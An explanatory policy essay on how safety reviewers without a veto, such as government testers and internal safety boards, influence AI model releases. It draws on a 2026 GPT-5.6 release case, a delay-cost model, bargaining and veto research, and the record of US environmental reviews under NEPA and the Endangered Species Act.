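# How safety reviewers without a veto can influence AI deployment decisions

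## What is a safety review that cannot refuse a project?

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to hold back the full release of its GPT-5.6 models, and the company gave only a small group of partners access, as it explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Officials were then building a review process under a presidential order signed earlier that month. The order expressly creates no power to license AI models.

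A safety review that cannot refuse a project is a form of non-binding review. Law or custom requires the review before a decision, but the decision-maker may disregard the verdict. Wildlife agencies comment on dams and roads this way, as do lawyers and security teams on new products inside companies. These reviewers can still change a project. Consulting them takes time, which costs money, so a developer who expects an objection may alter the design in advance to get through faster.

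### From advice to veto

Safety reviewers have varying degrees of power, and the weakest can only give advice that the decision-maker may ignore. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group works this way, at least on paper. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for the most serious risks, the group recommends the safeguards a new model needs, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations.

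A duty to consult goes one step further, requiring the decision-maker to ask others first but leaving them free to decide. The June order, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains a small example. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency determines which systems count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Director does this "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, among others, but the order does not require the Director to agree with them.

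Some reviews require companies to wait for a set period before they proceed. Companies that plan a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, whether or not any official objects. The June order creates no legal duty to wait, because developers choose whether to take part. Those that do may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

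A reviewer with the power to suspend can stop a project temporarily. For example, OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a model's launch over safety concerns, as Jay Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024.

A veto is the power to stop a project for good, against the will of those who run it. Regulators can veto rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, which need advance approval. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses both as models for what governments might one day require before a company trains a very large AI system.

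Delay gives reviewers influence in the middle of this scale, under a duty to consult, a duty to wait or a short suspension. Optional advice does not delay the developer, and a veto stops the project whether or not waiting would harm the developer. Long suspensions are a borderline case. A model held back for a year would probably face newer competitors when it was released, so a power to suspend without limit is close to a veto, whatever it is called.

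Formal power is also a poor guide to power in practice, largely because of the sign-off, a reviewer's recorded statement that the review is finished and the project may go on. A sign-off may or may not be formally required. In July 2026, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after further government testing. A White House official rejected that description in the same article, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The two accounts can both be true. If a developer will not release a model until the reviewers have finished, the reviewers control the release date, even though the law gives them no say over it.

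Such arrangements also differ in their default at expiry, which is what happens if the time for review runs out without a verdict. Companies may close a merger once the waiting period has ended and nobody has gone to court, whereas a rocket without an approval stays on the ground. If the project goes ahead by default, the reviewer can delay the developer only by a fixed number of days, and an understaffed reviewer misses its chance to act. If the project has to wait for approval, an office can hold it up indefinitely by doing nothing.

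The American arrangements of 2026 were vague about when a developer could release a model. The June order caps the government's early access at 30 days but doesn't specify what happens afterwards. Since it leaves release to the developer, the developer may presumably proceed then. The GPT-5.6 preview had no such limit, and OpenAI's help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, listed no date for general availability. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it settled the matter.

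### Information, delay and warning

Suppose a tester finds that a model will help write malicious software when the user splits the request into harmless-looking parts, and the developer fixes the flaw before release. The developer might have done so for at least three reasons.

The developer may have fixed the flaw because it hadn't known about it and was glad to be told. In that case the reviewer supplied information, and the developer would have made the fix even if the review had taken only an afternoon. Or the developer may have known about the flaw, thought it minor and planned to release the model anyway, until it became clear that the tester's follow-up questions would take three weeks and that a fix would make most of them unnecessary. In that case the reviewer supplied delay. Or the developer may have feared that the tester would report the flaw to a government department that could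 pull the model from the market, in which case the reviewer supplied a warning of binding action by someone else. A backstop power is a binding power of this kind that remains in the background, held either by the reviewer or by someone who listens to the reviewer.

Only the fix made to save three weeks is a case of influence through delay. From outside, all three cases look the same, since a review took place and the model changed, but they respond differently when circumstances change. A faster review would weaken the influence of delay but not that of information. A reviewer that finds nothing new has no information to offer, though it may still delay the developer by a month. If the department with the binding power loses interest, the warning has little influence, however good the tests are.

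In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a related distinction between oversight and control. They start from research on company boards, in which control means the capacity to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means watching what others do. They classify testing a model for weaknesses before deployment as oversight, and argue that oversight can prevent harm only if somebody with control acts on the findings. This describes the reviewer who supplies information fairly well, but it fits the other two less well. A duty to wait already constrains the developer, if only for a few weeks, and a warning works because the reviewer can reach someone else who has control.

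The GPT-5.6 case shows how hard the three are to separate. Axios reported that earlier in June the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two models made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which in effect forced them off the market. A company that has just seen this happen to a rival has a reason to accept a government request, regardless of how much a few weeks' delay would hurt it. The order's disclaimer would have offered limited reassurance, because it covers licensing under the new framework and a later clause preserves the authority departments already have by law. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)), which is some evidence that fear of a ban was not the reason. But this is one unnamed source, and talking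 to officials early is different from agreeing to limit a launch. OpenAI said the limited preview was the strongest path to broader availability within weeks, which is equally consistent with wanting to shorten the wait and wanting to avoid a ban.

### Who reviews AI models

The reviewer closest to the developer is its own safety group. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The board committee that can delay launches oversees the leadership's decisions.

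The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its unclassified evaluations focus on demonstrable risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office was still called CAISI during the GPT-5.6 review. Its name changed recently because an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explained.

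CAISI is a small office. A November 2026 Associated Press story, carried by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that it had $10 million a year in funding, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might mute CAISI's findings, while others thought the arrangement could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A reviewer who reports directly to the White House can warn more credibly, but outsiders have less reason to trust the information that reviewer supplies.

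The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models and has no regulatory powers. Private evaluators, such as the research non-profit METR, test models by agreement with the developer, so the developer has a large say in what they see and for how long. OpenAI also had outside human experts try to break GPT-5.6's safeguards before and during the preview.

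Auditors are the newest kind of reviewer. Six companies that had signed an accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Auditors in other industries mostly check whether a company follows its stated procedures, whereas monitoring a model's safety is closer to what the evaluators do.

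### When the review takes place

A safety review can take place before training, before the developer's staff start using the model, or before its public release. In October 2026, three US agencies, including NIST, published voluntary guidance that recommends a structured risk assessment before training runs, evaluations and deployments. Under the guidance, the company's leadership has to be satisfied before work starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so the decision stays inside the company.

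Developers use new models for their own coding and research well before customers see them, but the stage before this internal use gets less public attention than the launch. OpenAI's framework accounts for internal use only for the most dangerous systems. It requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models that reach "High" capability, and also during development for those that reach "Critical", regardless of release plans. The review in Executive Order 14409 comes after training and internal testing, in the last weeks before the developer shares the model with outside partners.

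By then the developer has made its most expensive choices. Training the most capable systems takes months and occupies a large part of a company's computing power, as Belfield pointed out in 2024. It also determines most of what the model can do. If a reviewer objects to an underlying ability, such as finding security holes in software, the developer cannot simply remove it, and training a replacement would take much of that time and computing power again.

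A late review can mainly change the safeguards around the model. The developer can train it further to refuse certain requests, add automatic filters that check answers as the model produces them, watch accounts for signs of misuse, or restrict who gets access. GPT-5.6 had safeguards of all these kinds. Under Belfield's proposal for regulation at the point of release, regulators could similarly require more tests, more safeguards, or further rounds of training on different data. These measures are worth having, and some take days or weeks instead of months. But the model still has the abilities that a filter blocks, and a determined user may get around the filter.

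Before training starts, the developer can still change the plan, including the size of the run, the data and the security of the site. Belfield argues that a review at this stage would add little burden, because companies already assess risks while they plan. However, the reviewer has no model to test. Belfield explains that regulators have used the amount of computing power as a rough stand-in for danger because governments often learn what a system can do only after training or even after deployment. A reviewer who objects to a training plan must therefore rely on a forecast, which the developer can dispute without having to account for a test result.

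## How can reviewers change a design they cannot block?

A developer that expects a reviewer to object can change the design, wait out the review, find a way around it, or go ahead against the advice. A reviewer without a veto cannot remove any of these options, but can make some of them less attractive. The developer will change the design when that becomes the most attractive option.

### What each option costs

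Each week that a release waits has a delay cost for the developer. A government department, or whoever else holds a backstop power, might also use it against the original design. Changing the design costs money too, and may make the product less attractive to customers. But if the reviewer has fewer questions about the new version, the review will be shorter, and binding action may be less likely.

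A simple formula compares these costs. Let c be the delay cost per week, t₀ the expected weeks of review for the original design, and t₁ the expected weeks for the changed one. Let q₀ and q₁ be the chances that somebody uses a backstop power against each design, and L the loss if they do. Submitting the original design then costs the developer c·t₀ + q₀·L on average. If the change itself costs K, submitting the changed design costs K + c·t₁ + q₁·L. The developer therefore prefers the change when:

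K < c(t₀ − t₁) + (q₀ − q₁)L

The first part of the right-hand side is the value of the weeks saved, and the second is the value of a lower risk of binding action. The formula leaves out changes a developer makes simply because the review revealed a flaw.

Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $20 million, and the review would take six weeks for the original design but two weeks for a safer one. Switching to the safer design would save four weeks, worth $80 million, so the developer would make the change if it cost $50 million but not if it cost $100 million.

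Suppose a government department could also pull the model from the market, costing the developer $1 billion. If the change cuts the chance of a withdrawal from 5% to zero, it is worth another $50 million to the developer. The most the developer would pay for it rises from $80 million to $130 million, so the $100 million change becomes worthwhile.

Finally, suppose the developer finds a way around the review that costs $30 million and carries no risk of a ban. The total costs are then as follows.

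| What the developer does | Total cost with delay alone | Total cost with delay and a possible ban |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the original design and waits | $120 million | $170 million |
| Makes the $50 million change and submits | $90 million | $90 million |
| Makes the $100 million change and submits | $140 million | $140 million |
| Goes round the review | $30 million | $30 million |

Neither change would work now, because even a change that cost nothing would still require a two-week review costing $40 million, so the developer would still bypass the reviewer. The developer's cheapest way to avoid review limits the reviewer's influence, however long the review of the original design would have taken.

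A backstop power can make bypassing the review more expensive. If bypassing it led to a ban one time in ten, the expected cost would be $130 million. The developer would then make the $50 million change but still refuse the $100 million one.

Political scientists have described similar workarounds in legislatures. McCarty, in *Proposal rights, veto rights, and political bargaining*, argues that a formal right to block a deal may give its holder little real power, because whoever proposes the deal can bypass the partners who would be hardest to win over. Garwe, Engst and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Strategies*, argue that governments also use timing, speeding up or slowing down their bills when control of the second chamber may be about to change. A developer could likewise bring a launch forward so that it happens before a new review starts.

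Decision-makers can also lose little by going ahead against advice, even when a court has the power to intervene later. In December 2008, German lawmakers passed an act that let federal investigators secretly monitor what suspects did online. Constitutional lawyers had pointed out that Germany's constitutional court had struck down a state law with virtually the same provisions only months earlier. According to *Signalling non-compliance threats*, the court later found several parts of the new act unconstitutional and told the lawmakers to revise it, and some scholars thought the revised act only appeared to comply with the ruling. In the formula, the chance of binding action was high but the loss was small.

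The law can make decision-makers wait for a reviewer's opinion without giving the reviewer a veto. In March 1979 the European Commission proposed a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener made from cereals. The Council of Ministers had to ask the European Parliament for its opinion, though it didn't have to follow it. According to Penguin Companion to EU's *Isoglucose case*, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Council could not adopt the regulation without that opinion. A law passed without proper consultation is void, according to a commentary on a later dispute, *Case C-65/93, European Parliament v. Council of the European Union*.

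### Avoidable and fixed delay

The formula depends on the avoidable delay, t₀ − t₁, rather than the total length of the review. The avoidable delay is the part of the waiting time that a change of design would remove.

A short delay for risky designs alone can influence a developer more than a long delay for every design. If every design has to wait ten weeks, the developer in the example loses $200 million whatever it submits, so the wait gives it no reason to change anything. If a risky design has to wait three weeks and a safe one doesn't have to wait, the developer loses at most $60 million, and it would pay up to that much to make the design safe.

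A fixed wait still gives reviewers time to study the model, and they may find a flaw the developer wants to fix or alert someone with binding powers. These benefits come from information and warning, so reviewers could achieve them at no cost to the developer if the wait overlapped with work the developer had to finish anyway. A testing backlog is also a fixed delay. A developer that waits a month because the testers are busy with another company's model loses a month of sales, and it could not have avoided the loss by changing its design.

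One important exception is that a developer can avoid a fixed wait if it can change the design so that no review is needed. For example, a developer could try to stay below the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 by making a model worse at finding security holes. If it succeeded, it would avoid the whole wait of up to 30 days, worth about $86 million in the invented example. This might make the model safer, but it might also lead the developer to weaken only the abilities that the government measures, although a secret threshold is hard to target.

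Review times often depend on what the applicant submits or how it has behaved. Decker (2003), in *Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting*, studied how long American environmental agencies took to issue permits for major industrial projects. Plants with fewer past violations got their permits faster. New plants had no record to check, and voluntary pollution control affected how long their permits took. Decker wanted to explain why so many firms obey environmental rules when inspections are rare and penalties are low, and faster permits are plausibly part of the reason.

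But these agencies could refuse a permit, so the study is evidence about how delay varies, not about reviewers without a veto. It also measured the applicant's conduct more than the project's design. A firm with a clean record may simply write better applications. Permit times also varied with local unemployment, which an applicant can do little about.

American environmental reviews took a median of 2.8 years when they required a full impact statement and four months when the project qualified for the shortest track, according to Pleune's testimony to the US House of Representatives. A developer who can move a project from the long track to the short one saves years, but many projects are too big or too unusual to qualify.

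The threat of a slow review works only if the developer knows which changes would shorten the review and believes that the reviewer will move faster once they are made. If the reviewer never explains which features are slowing the review down, the developer may decide that waiting is safer than spending money on the wrong change. If the reviewer responds to each concession with a new demand, developers will learn that a changed design takes as long as an unchanged one and stop making changes.

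The formula also assigns the same cost to every week of delay, which is often wrong. Legal Planet's *NEPA as a veto point* explains that lawsuits over environmental reviews, which the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires, can delay a project until rising financing costs make it infeasible. The first weeks of a delay may cost a developer almost nothing, but a later week may cause it to lose a contract or its lead over a competitor.

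### Changes made before the review

An anticipatory change is one that a developer makes to a design before submitting it, because the developer expects the reviewer to object. The reviewer's files may contain no record of the change.

In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this principle the rule of anticipated reactions. One of his examples was Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official in the British Foreign Office. Asked how much public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could name only one occasion when it had forced the Foreign Office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked most of the influence. Officials considered almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to their plans. Because they avoided policies likely to cause trouble, they seldom had to reverse one.

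More recent evidence comes from the British Parliament. For *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), Russell and Gover followed 12 government bills and interviewed over 100 people closely involved in them. Officials said they thought about Parliament from the early stages of a bill. In its guide to making legislation, the government tells departments to prepare for Parliament by working out possible concessions and fallback positions.

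Russell and Gover distinguish this deliberate planning from a subtler habit, in which ministers absorb the views of their own party's MPs and no longer notice that they are adjusting to them. Similarly, engineers at an AI company who have been through several reviews might add a safeguard because that is how the company builds models, after everyone has forgotten that a tester once asked for it.

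Reviewers can have more influence when developers anticipate their objections, because early changes usually cost less. Suppose the change in the example costs $100 million after training but would have cost $60 million at the planning stage. If the reviewer cannot ban deployment, making the change saves the developer four weeks, worth $80 million. The developer will therefore make the change if it foresees the objection during planning, but not if it first learns of the objection after training. Reviewers can thus win larger changes if they publish their criteria and keep to them.

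A developer who knows which dangerous requests the reviewer will try can train the model to refuse those and neglect similar ones. Reviewers can reduce this problem by publishing the kinds of harm they look for but keeping the exact requests secret.

### Is the threat to delay credible?

In bargaining theory, the more patient side tends to get better terms. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and who each lose something with every round that passes without agreement. If each loses a fixed amount per round, and the player who makes the first offer loses less, that player gets the whole pie, however small the difference.

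The result is less extreme if the pie loses a fixed percentage of its value in each round. Let δ₁ be the fraction that survives each round for the player who makes the first offer, and δ₂ the fraction for the other player. The first player's share is then:

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

The first player gets about 84% of the pie if they lose 1% a round and the other player loses 5%, but only about 17% if the losses are reversed.

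Both players can work this out beforehand, so they agree in the first round. The prospect of delay can thus shape an agreement even when no delay occurs. Unlike the players in the model, the two sides in a safety review aren't dividing a sum of money, and each may be unsure how much waiting hurts the other. Laboratory experiments with this kind of bargaining have also given the theory only limited support.

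The idea nevertheless seems useful outside the laboratory. In France, bills go back and forth between the two houses of parliament until they agree or a rule ends the process. *Bicameral Negotiations* (Tsebelis and Money, 1995) modelled this as a bargaining game. Tsebelis and Money later analysed six French laws in *The process of intercameral bargaining* (2009) to examine their assumption that impatience to reach agreement drives such negotiations.

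Delay may also hurt the safety reviewer. Staff who spend another month on one model cannot test the next one, and politicians may blame them for holding up an industry. If the review is voluntary, the developer may not come back. A developer who knows this may suspect that a threat to delay is a bluff.

American presidents face the same suspicion when they threaten to veto a bill. In *Veto Bargaining*, the political scientist Charles Cameron treats it as a puzzle that words alone could matter when the stakes are so high. His later survey of the research, *The Presidential Veto*, explains that Congress is often unsure what the president will accept, so it can learn something from a threat. Some threats are bluffs, and presidents may even veto a bill they find acceptable in the hope of getting a better one, at the risk of getting none. Still, threats are very common when the opposing party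 controls Congress, and they appear to win concessions.

Safety reviewers have one advantage over presidents because they often don't need to make a threat. A model that behaves strangely in tests takes longer to examine, and a conscientious tester will spend the extra time whether or not this influences the developer. The developer can believe this delay will happen because the reviewer would only be doing its job. A deliberate slowdown is less believable and harder to defend in public.

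How much a reviewer gains by threatening delay also depends on what happens when the review period ends. If the project must wait for a sign-off, the reviewer can delay it by doing nothing, so the threat is easy to believe. But if the project goes ahead without one, a threat of further delay carries little weight unless the developer has promised to wait or someone with binding powers is prepared to step in.

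When a reviewer deals with the same developers repeatedly, losing a month to hold up one model may be worthwhile if they submit safer models for years afterwards. Cameron describes work by Nolan McCarty that found this pattern in presidential vetoes. Early in a term, a president has good reason to veto bills so that he looks tough in later negotiations. Congress understands this and avoids sending him bills he would veto, so vetoes are less frequent at the start of the term.

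Developers can also consider how one review will affect later ones. A company may refuse an easy change if it thinks agreeing would lead the reviewer to expect more next time. But a company with several launches planned may accept a difficult change now if it expects the goodwill to save it weeks on each of the next models. The formula leaves out this benefit because it covers only a single review.

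The best direct evidence that a body without a veto can gain influence through delay comes from the European Parliament. *The Power to Delay* (Kardasheva, 2009) examined all 925 proposals that completed the EU's consultation procedure between May 1999 and April 2007. Kardasheva found that although the Parliament could give only an opinion under this procedure, its power to delay proposals let it substantially influence the resulting laws.

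The influence, however, depended on the type of issue, on whether the European Commission supported the Parliament, and on whether the Parliament could link its opinion to other proposals on which it shared the power to decide. That last condition looks like a case of repeated dealings combined with a backstop power. The Council had a reason to listen to the Parliament's opinion on one law because it needed the Parliament's agreement on another. A reviewer with nothing else to offer or withhold would probably have less influence.

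### Measuring influence that leaves no record

The number of times a reviewer objects is a poor measure of its influence. According to Cameron, presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20% of very important bills when the opposing party controlled Congress. Neither figure includes the bills that Congress rewrote or abandoned because it expected a veto.

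Such counts also mix trivial cases with important ones. In June 1947, President Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the century's most important labour laws, and a bill for the relief of a single child's guardian, and each counts as one veto. A tally of safety objections could similarly give a missing line in a user manual the same weight as a dangerous capability.

Counts of successes can also mislead. In the British study, opposition members had signed 2,941 of the 4,361 amendments proposed to the 12 bills. *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016) warns that the usual figures overstate both the government's success with amendments and everyone else's failure. It traced the government's own amendments to their origins and found that most of the substantial ones responded to pressure from Parliament. The opposition proposed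 many of its failed amendments to start a debate or embarrass ministers, rather than to change the law.

A lack of objections doesn't prove hidden influence either. Between 1950 and 2008, presidents vetoed an average of about 3.5 bills per two-year Congress when their own party controlled it, and somewhat over 12 when it didn't. (These averages exclude bills for the benefit of individuals and bills that presidents left unsigned at the end of a Congress.) The low figure mostly reflects agreement, since a president has little reason to veto bills he likes. Similarly, if a safety reviewer has approved ten models in a row, the developers may have fixed problems beforehand to avoid objections. But the models may also have been safe all along, or the reviewer may have missed the problems or stopped objecting because nobody listened.

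A theory that reviewers have influence because others anticipate their objections cannot be tested if every outcome counts as evidence for it. To show that a review had influence, researchers need evidence of what the developer would have done without it. Comparable evidence is very hard to get for the presidential veto, because every American president has had one. It should be easier to get for safety reviews, since some projects go through review and others don't.

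Dated plans from before the review are probably the most useful evidence of whether it influenced the design. If an early plan had no account monitoring, and a later one added it with a note that testers were likely to ask for it, the developer was anticipating the review. If the monitoring was in the plan before anyone proposed a review, the reviewer deserves no credit for it. Interviews can help fill the gaps, but both sides have reasons to slant their answers, since reviewers want to justify their budgets and companies may want to look responsible or independent.

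Researchers could also compare projects just above and just below the threshold for review, or the same company's projects before and after a review began. If developers make safer designs only where a review is likely, that suggests the reviewer influences them. Researchers could separate the effect of delay from the effect of information by studying cases where the avoidable delay changes. Suppose an agency hires more testers and cuts the review of risky designs from six weeks to three, while safe ones still take two. A safer design now avoids one week of delay instead of four. If delay was the reason for the expensive changes, developers should make fewer of them, even though the testers find just as many flaws. If they make as many as before, the reviewer's influence probably came from what it told them, or from fear of someone with the power to act.

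Visible reversals are informative even when rare. Friedrich suggested that a reviewer that has once forced a decision-maker to change course has probably influenced many other decisions too. This is a hypothesis, because a developer may reverse one decision for reasons that will never recur. But outsiders have little reason to believe in a reviewer's hidden influence if it has never visibly changed a project, delayed one, or worried a developer enough to plan around it.

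## What has environmental consultation shown about delay as influence?

The United States has required environmental reviews of federal projects since 1970, so researchers have decades of records to search for signs of their influence. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to study the harm a project might do before approving it. The Endangered Species Act requires the agency to consult wildlife experts about species at risk of extinction. Under both laws, the agency in charge of the project formally decides whether to proceed, but the review can delay it.

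### How a duty to study gained force

NEPA applies when a federal agency builds something itself or approves someone else's project, such as a gas pipeline. Large projects need an environmental impact statement, a full study of the likely effects and the alternatives. A shorter environmental assessment is enough if the agency expects no significant harm, and routine projects can qualify for a categorical exclusion, which involves the least work.

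NEPA requires an agency to take a "hard look" at a project's effects and make its decision openly, but it sets no environmental limits on the project itself, so an agency that has properly studied a harm may still accept it (Dobkin, 2025). In 1989 the Supreme Court considered a development permit from the US Forest Service, whose study had mostly recommended general steps to reduce harm outside the site. The Court ruled that the study did not need a final, detailed plan for reducing the harm or a worst-case analysis, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

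Under NEPA, the agency is responsible for its own study. The public and other agencies comment on a draft, but no independent reviewer has to approve the study. NEPA gets its force from the courts. Opponents can sue over the study, and a judge who finds it faulty can set aside the agency's decision until the agency redoes the study.

The Act gives little detail about what a study must contain, so judges worked out the requirements case by case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group critical of the results, lists typical complaints: an agency described an effect in words instead of quantifying it, used data that were too old, or overlooked one more alternative.

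In the cost formula, these lawsuits are a backstop power held by outsiders. Bargaining with these outsiders is difficult because a change that satisfies one group of opponents does not stop another from suing. A single reviewer, by contrast, can offer a quick review in return for a safer design.

An agency's loss in court doesn't always stop the project either. Federal appeals courts considered what remedy to order in three NEPA cases in 2025 and left the agency's action in place each time, according to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*. In one case, the judges returned the federal energy regulator's orders for correction but did not cancel them, partly because canceling them would have disrupted the projects.

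### How long the reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, timed 1,276 full environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018. They took an average of 4.5 years from the first public notice to the final decision (*Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)*, 2020). The median was 3.5 years, because a few very slow reviews, including two that took 21 and 25 years, pulled up the average. The Federal Highway Administration averaged 7.4 years, and the energy regulator 2.7.

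The median review time has since fallen from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). These figures exclude the wait between the final statement and the decision. Congress introduced a two-year deadline in 2023, but the Council thought it was too early to measure its effect.

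About 99% of NEPA reviews take one of the two shorter forms. The Department of Transportation's environmental assessments took 9.6 months on average. That figure omits the slowest reviews, because it covers only those that began and ended between 2021 and 2023.

These figures do not directly measure how much delay NEPA causes. The Council counted calendar time and did not try to identify the causes of delay. Its counts include time when a sponsor was looking for money or a local controversy was under way. They also leave out some of the time spent on reviews, because some agencies do much of the work before they publish the first notice.

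Some evidence suggests that delay has other causes too. Agencies generally must wait at least 30 days between the final statement and the decision, but the median gap was 2.8 months. The Council concluded that something other than its own rules was delaying these decisions.

### Is litigation rare or routine?

Critics of NEPA argue that opponents of projects use lawsuits mainly to delay them. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours reform of the law, examined 387 NEPA cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them, and the rate was about the same for challenges to full environmental impact statements. But an average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of an environmental study and the end of the appeal.

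Non-governmental organisations brought 72% of the challenges. In disputes over forest management, ten groups brought 67% of the cases but won only 23% of them. The Institute calculated that the cases these groups lost still delayed projects by an average of 3.7 years.

That calculation probably overstates the delay. The 4.2 years are counted from when the agency publishes its study, so they include the time before anyone sues. An agency may also be able to continue a project during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop, although a cautious lender might wait for the ruling.

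The sample is also incomplete, because most NEPA lawsuits start in district courts and a study of appeals misses disputes that ended there, as Legal Planet pointed out in *Collecting useful data on NEPA*. The missing cases were probably shorter, since nobody appealed them. The Breakthrough Institute later expanded its data to more than 1,400 cases from both levels of court in *The Procedural Hangover*, and acknowledged that this was still not every case. Legal Planet welcomed the admission in *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025) but complained that the report's conclusions did not reflect it.

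Even the number of appeals is uncertain. The Breakthrough Institute counted 387 cases over ten years, but Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's yearly figures for the same period add up to 234 decisions, presumably because the two groups define a NEPA case differently.

Defenders of the law reply that lawsuits are rare. Ruple and Race (2019), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, reviewed data on 1,499 federal court opinions over 13 years. They found that one in 450 NEPA decisions led to litigation, and that the rate of challenges fell over the period.

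Both sides can be right, because most NEPA reviews concern small projects that few people would challenge. Full statements make up about 1% of reviews but 42% of the appeals in the Breakthrough Institute's sample. If they attract the same share of all lawsuits, about 9% of full statements end up in court. This estimate is rough because it mixes two samples, but it suggests that large projects face a much higher risk of a lawsuit than the overall rate of one in 450.

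Even if every one of those lawsuits stopped work for 4.2 years, the expected delay per full statement would be less than five months. An agency with hundreds of projects can tolerate that, but a company with only one faces a 9% chance of losing several years, which could be enough to deter its lenders.

Ruple and Race also found that agencies were less likely to face a challenge when they had spent longer preparing the statement. Similarly, agencies with short review times, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely as others to end up in court, according to the R Street Institute (2021). Thorough studies may deter lawsuits, but the Forest Service also manages land that a few groups repeatedly sue over, so it might attract as many lawsuits even if its reviews took twice as long.

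### Longer studies or better projects?

When opponents sue over a study, the agency has a reason to improve the study, but not necessarily the project. In one case from 2025, an appeals court found that the Bureau of Land Management had not explained why its final plan departed from the standard it had used to compare the alternatives. In another, judges faulted a wildlife programme at the Department of Agriculture for not addressing contrary scientific evidence. Both agencies could respond by explaining themselves better without changing the project.

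Many agencies seem to practice defensive over-documentation, which means studying and writing up effects that hardly bear on the decision because leaving them out might lose a lawsuit. The Council on Environmental Quality (2019) collected the draft statements for 568 projects, which averaged 586 pages, not counting appendices. In a 2025 opinion that Mondaq quotes, Justice Brett Kavanaugh blamed intrusive court rulings for making "litigation-averse agencies" take ever more time.

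These extra pages are a kind of anticipatory change to the file instead of the design. In the formula, they reduce the chance that a court will intervene, and they usually cost less than moving a road or cancelling part of a mine. An agency that can protect itself by adding pages has less reason to make the project less harmful. A longer study may still turn up a problem that the agency wants to fix. In that case, the threat of delay prompts the longer study, but the agency changes the project because of what it learns.

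Under NEPA, a better design can also shorten the review. An agency may avoid a full environmental impact statement if it adds measures that reduce the expected harm below what the law treats as significant. Suppose a developer moves a planned road away from a wetland, and the agency can then approve it after a short assessment. At typical recent speeds, the change would save roughly a year and a half.

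It is hard to say how often this happens, because the 99% of projects on the shorter tracks include many that were always too minor for a full statement, and the figures do not separate these from projects that a developer redesigned to qualify.

Developers and agencies can also seek a shorter review by defining a project narrowly. In four of the appeals decided in 2025, opponents argued that an agency had left out connected projects, and the courts sided with the agency every time. In another case, opponents argued that some projects were too large for a categorical exclusion, and they also lost.

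There is therefore good evidence that NEPA lengthens documents, but only weak evidence that the threat of delay improves project designs. Court records are a poor source of evidence on such improvements because a developer who removes the most harmful part of a project early may never be sued.

### Advice that agencies rarely ignore

Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act works differently because the agency must consult an expert reviewer. The US Fish and Wildlife Service covers land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service covers sea life and fish such as salmon that move between rivers and the sea.

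If the agency decides that a project will have no effect on a protected species, it can go ahead without consulting anyone. Otherwise it discusses the project informally with the relevant service. The consultation ends there if the service agrees that the project is unlikely to do harm.

If harm is likely, formal consultation follows, and the service writes a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardise the species' survival or damage legally protected habitat. If it would, the service must suggest alternatives that avoid the problem. If there are none, the agency cannot legally proceed unless a cabinet-level committee grants an exemption.

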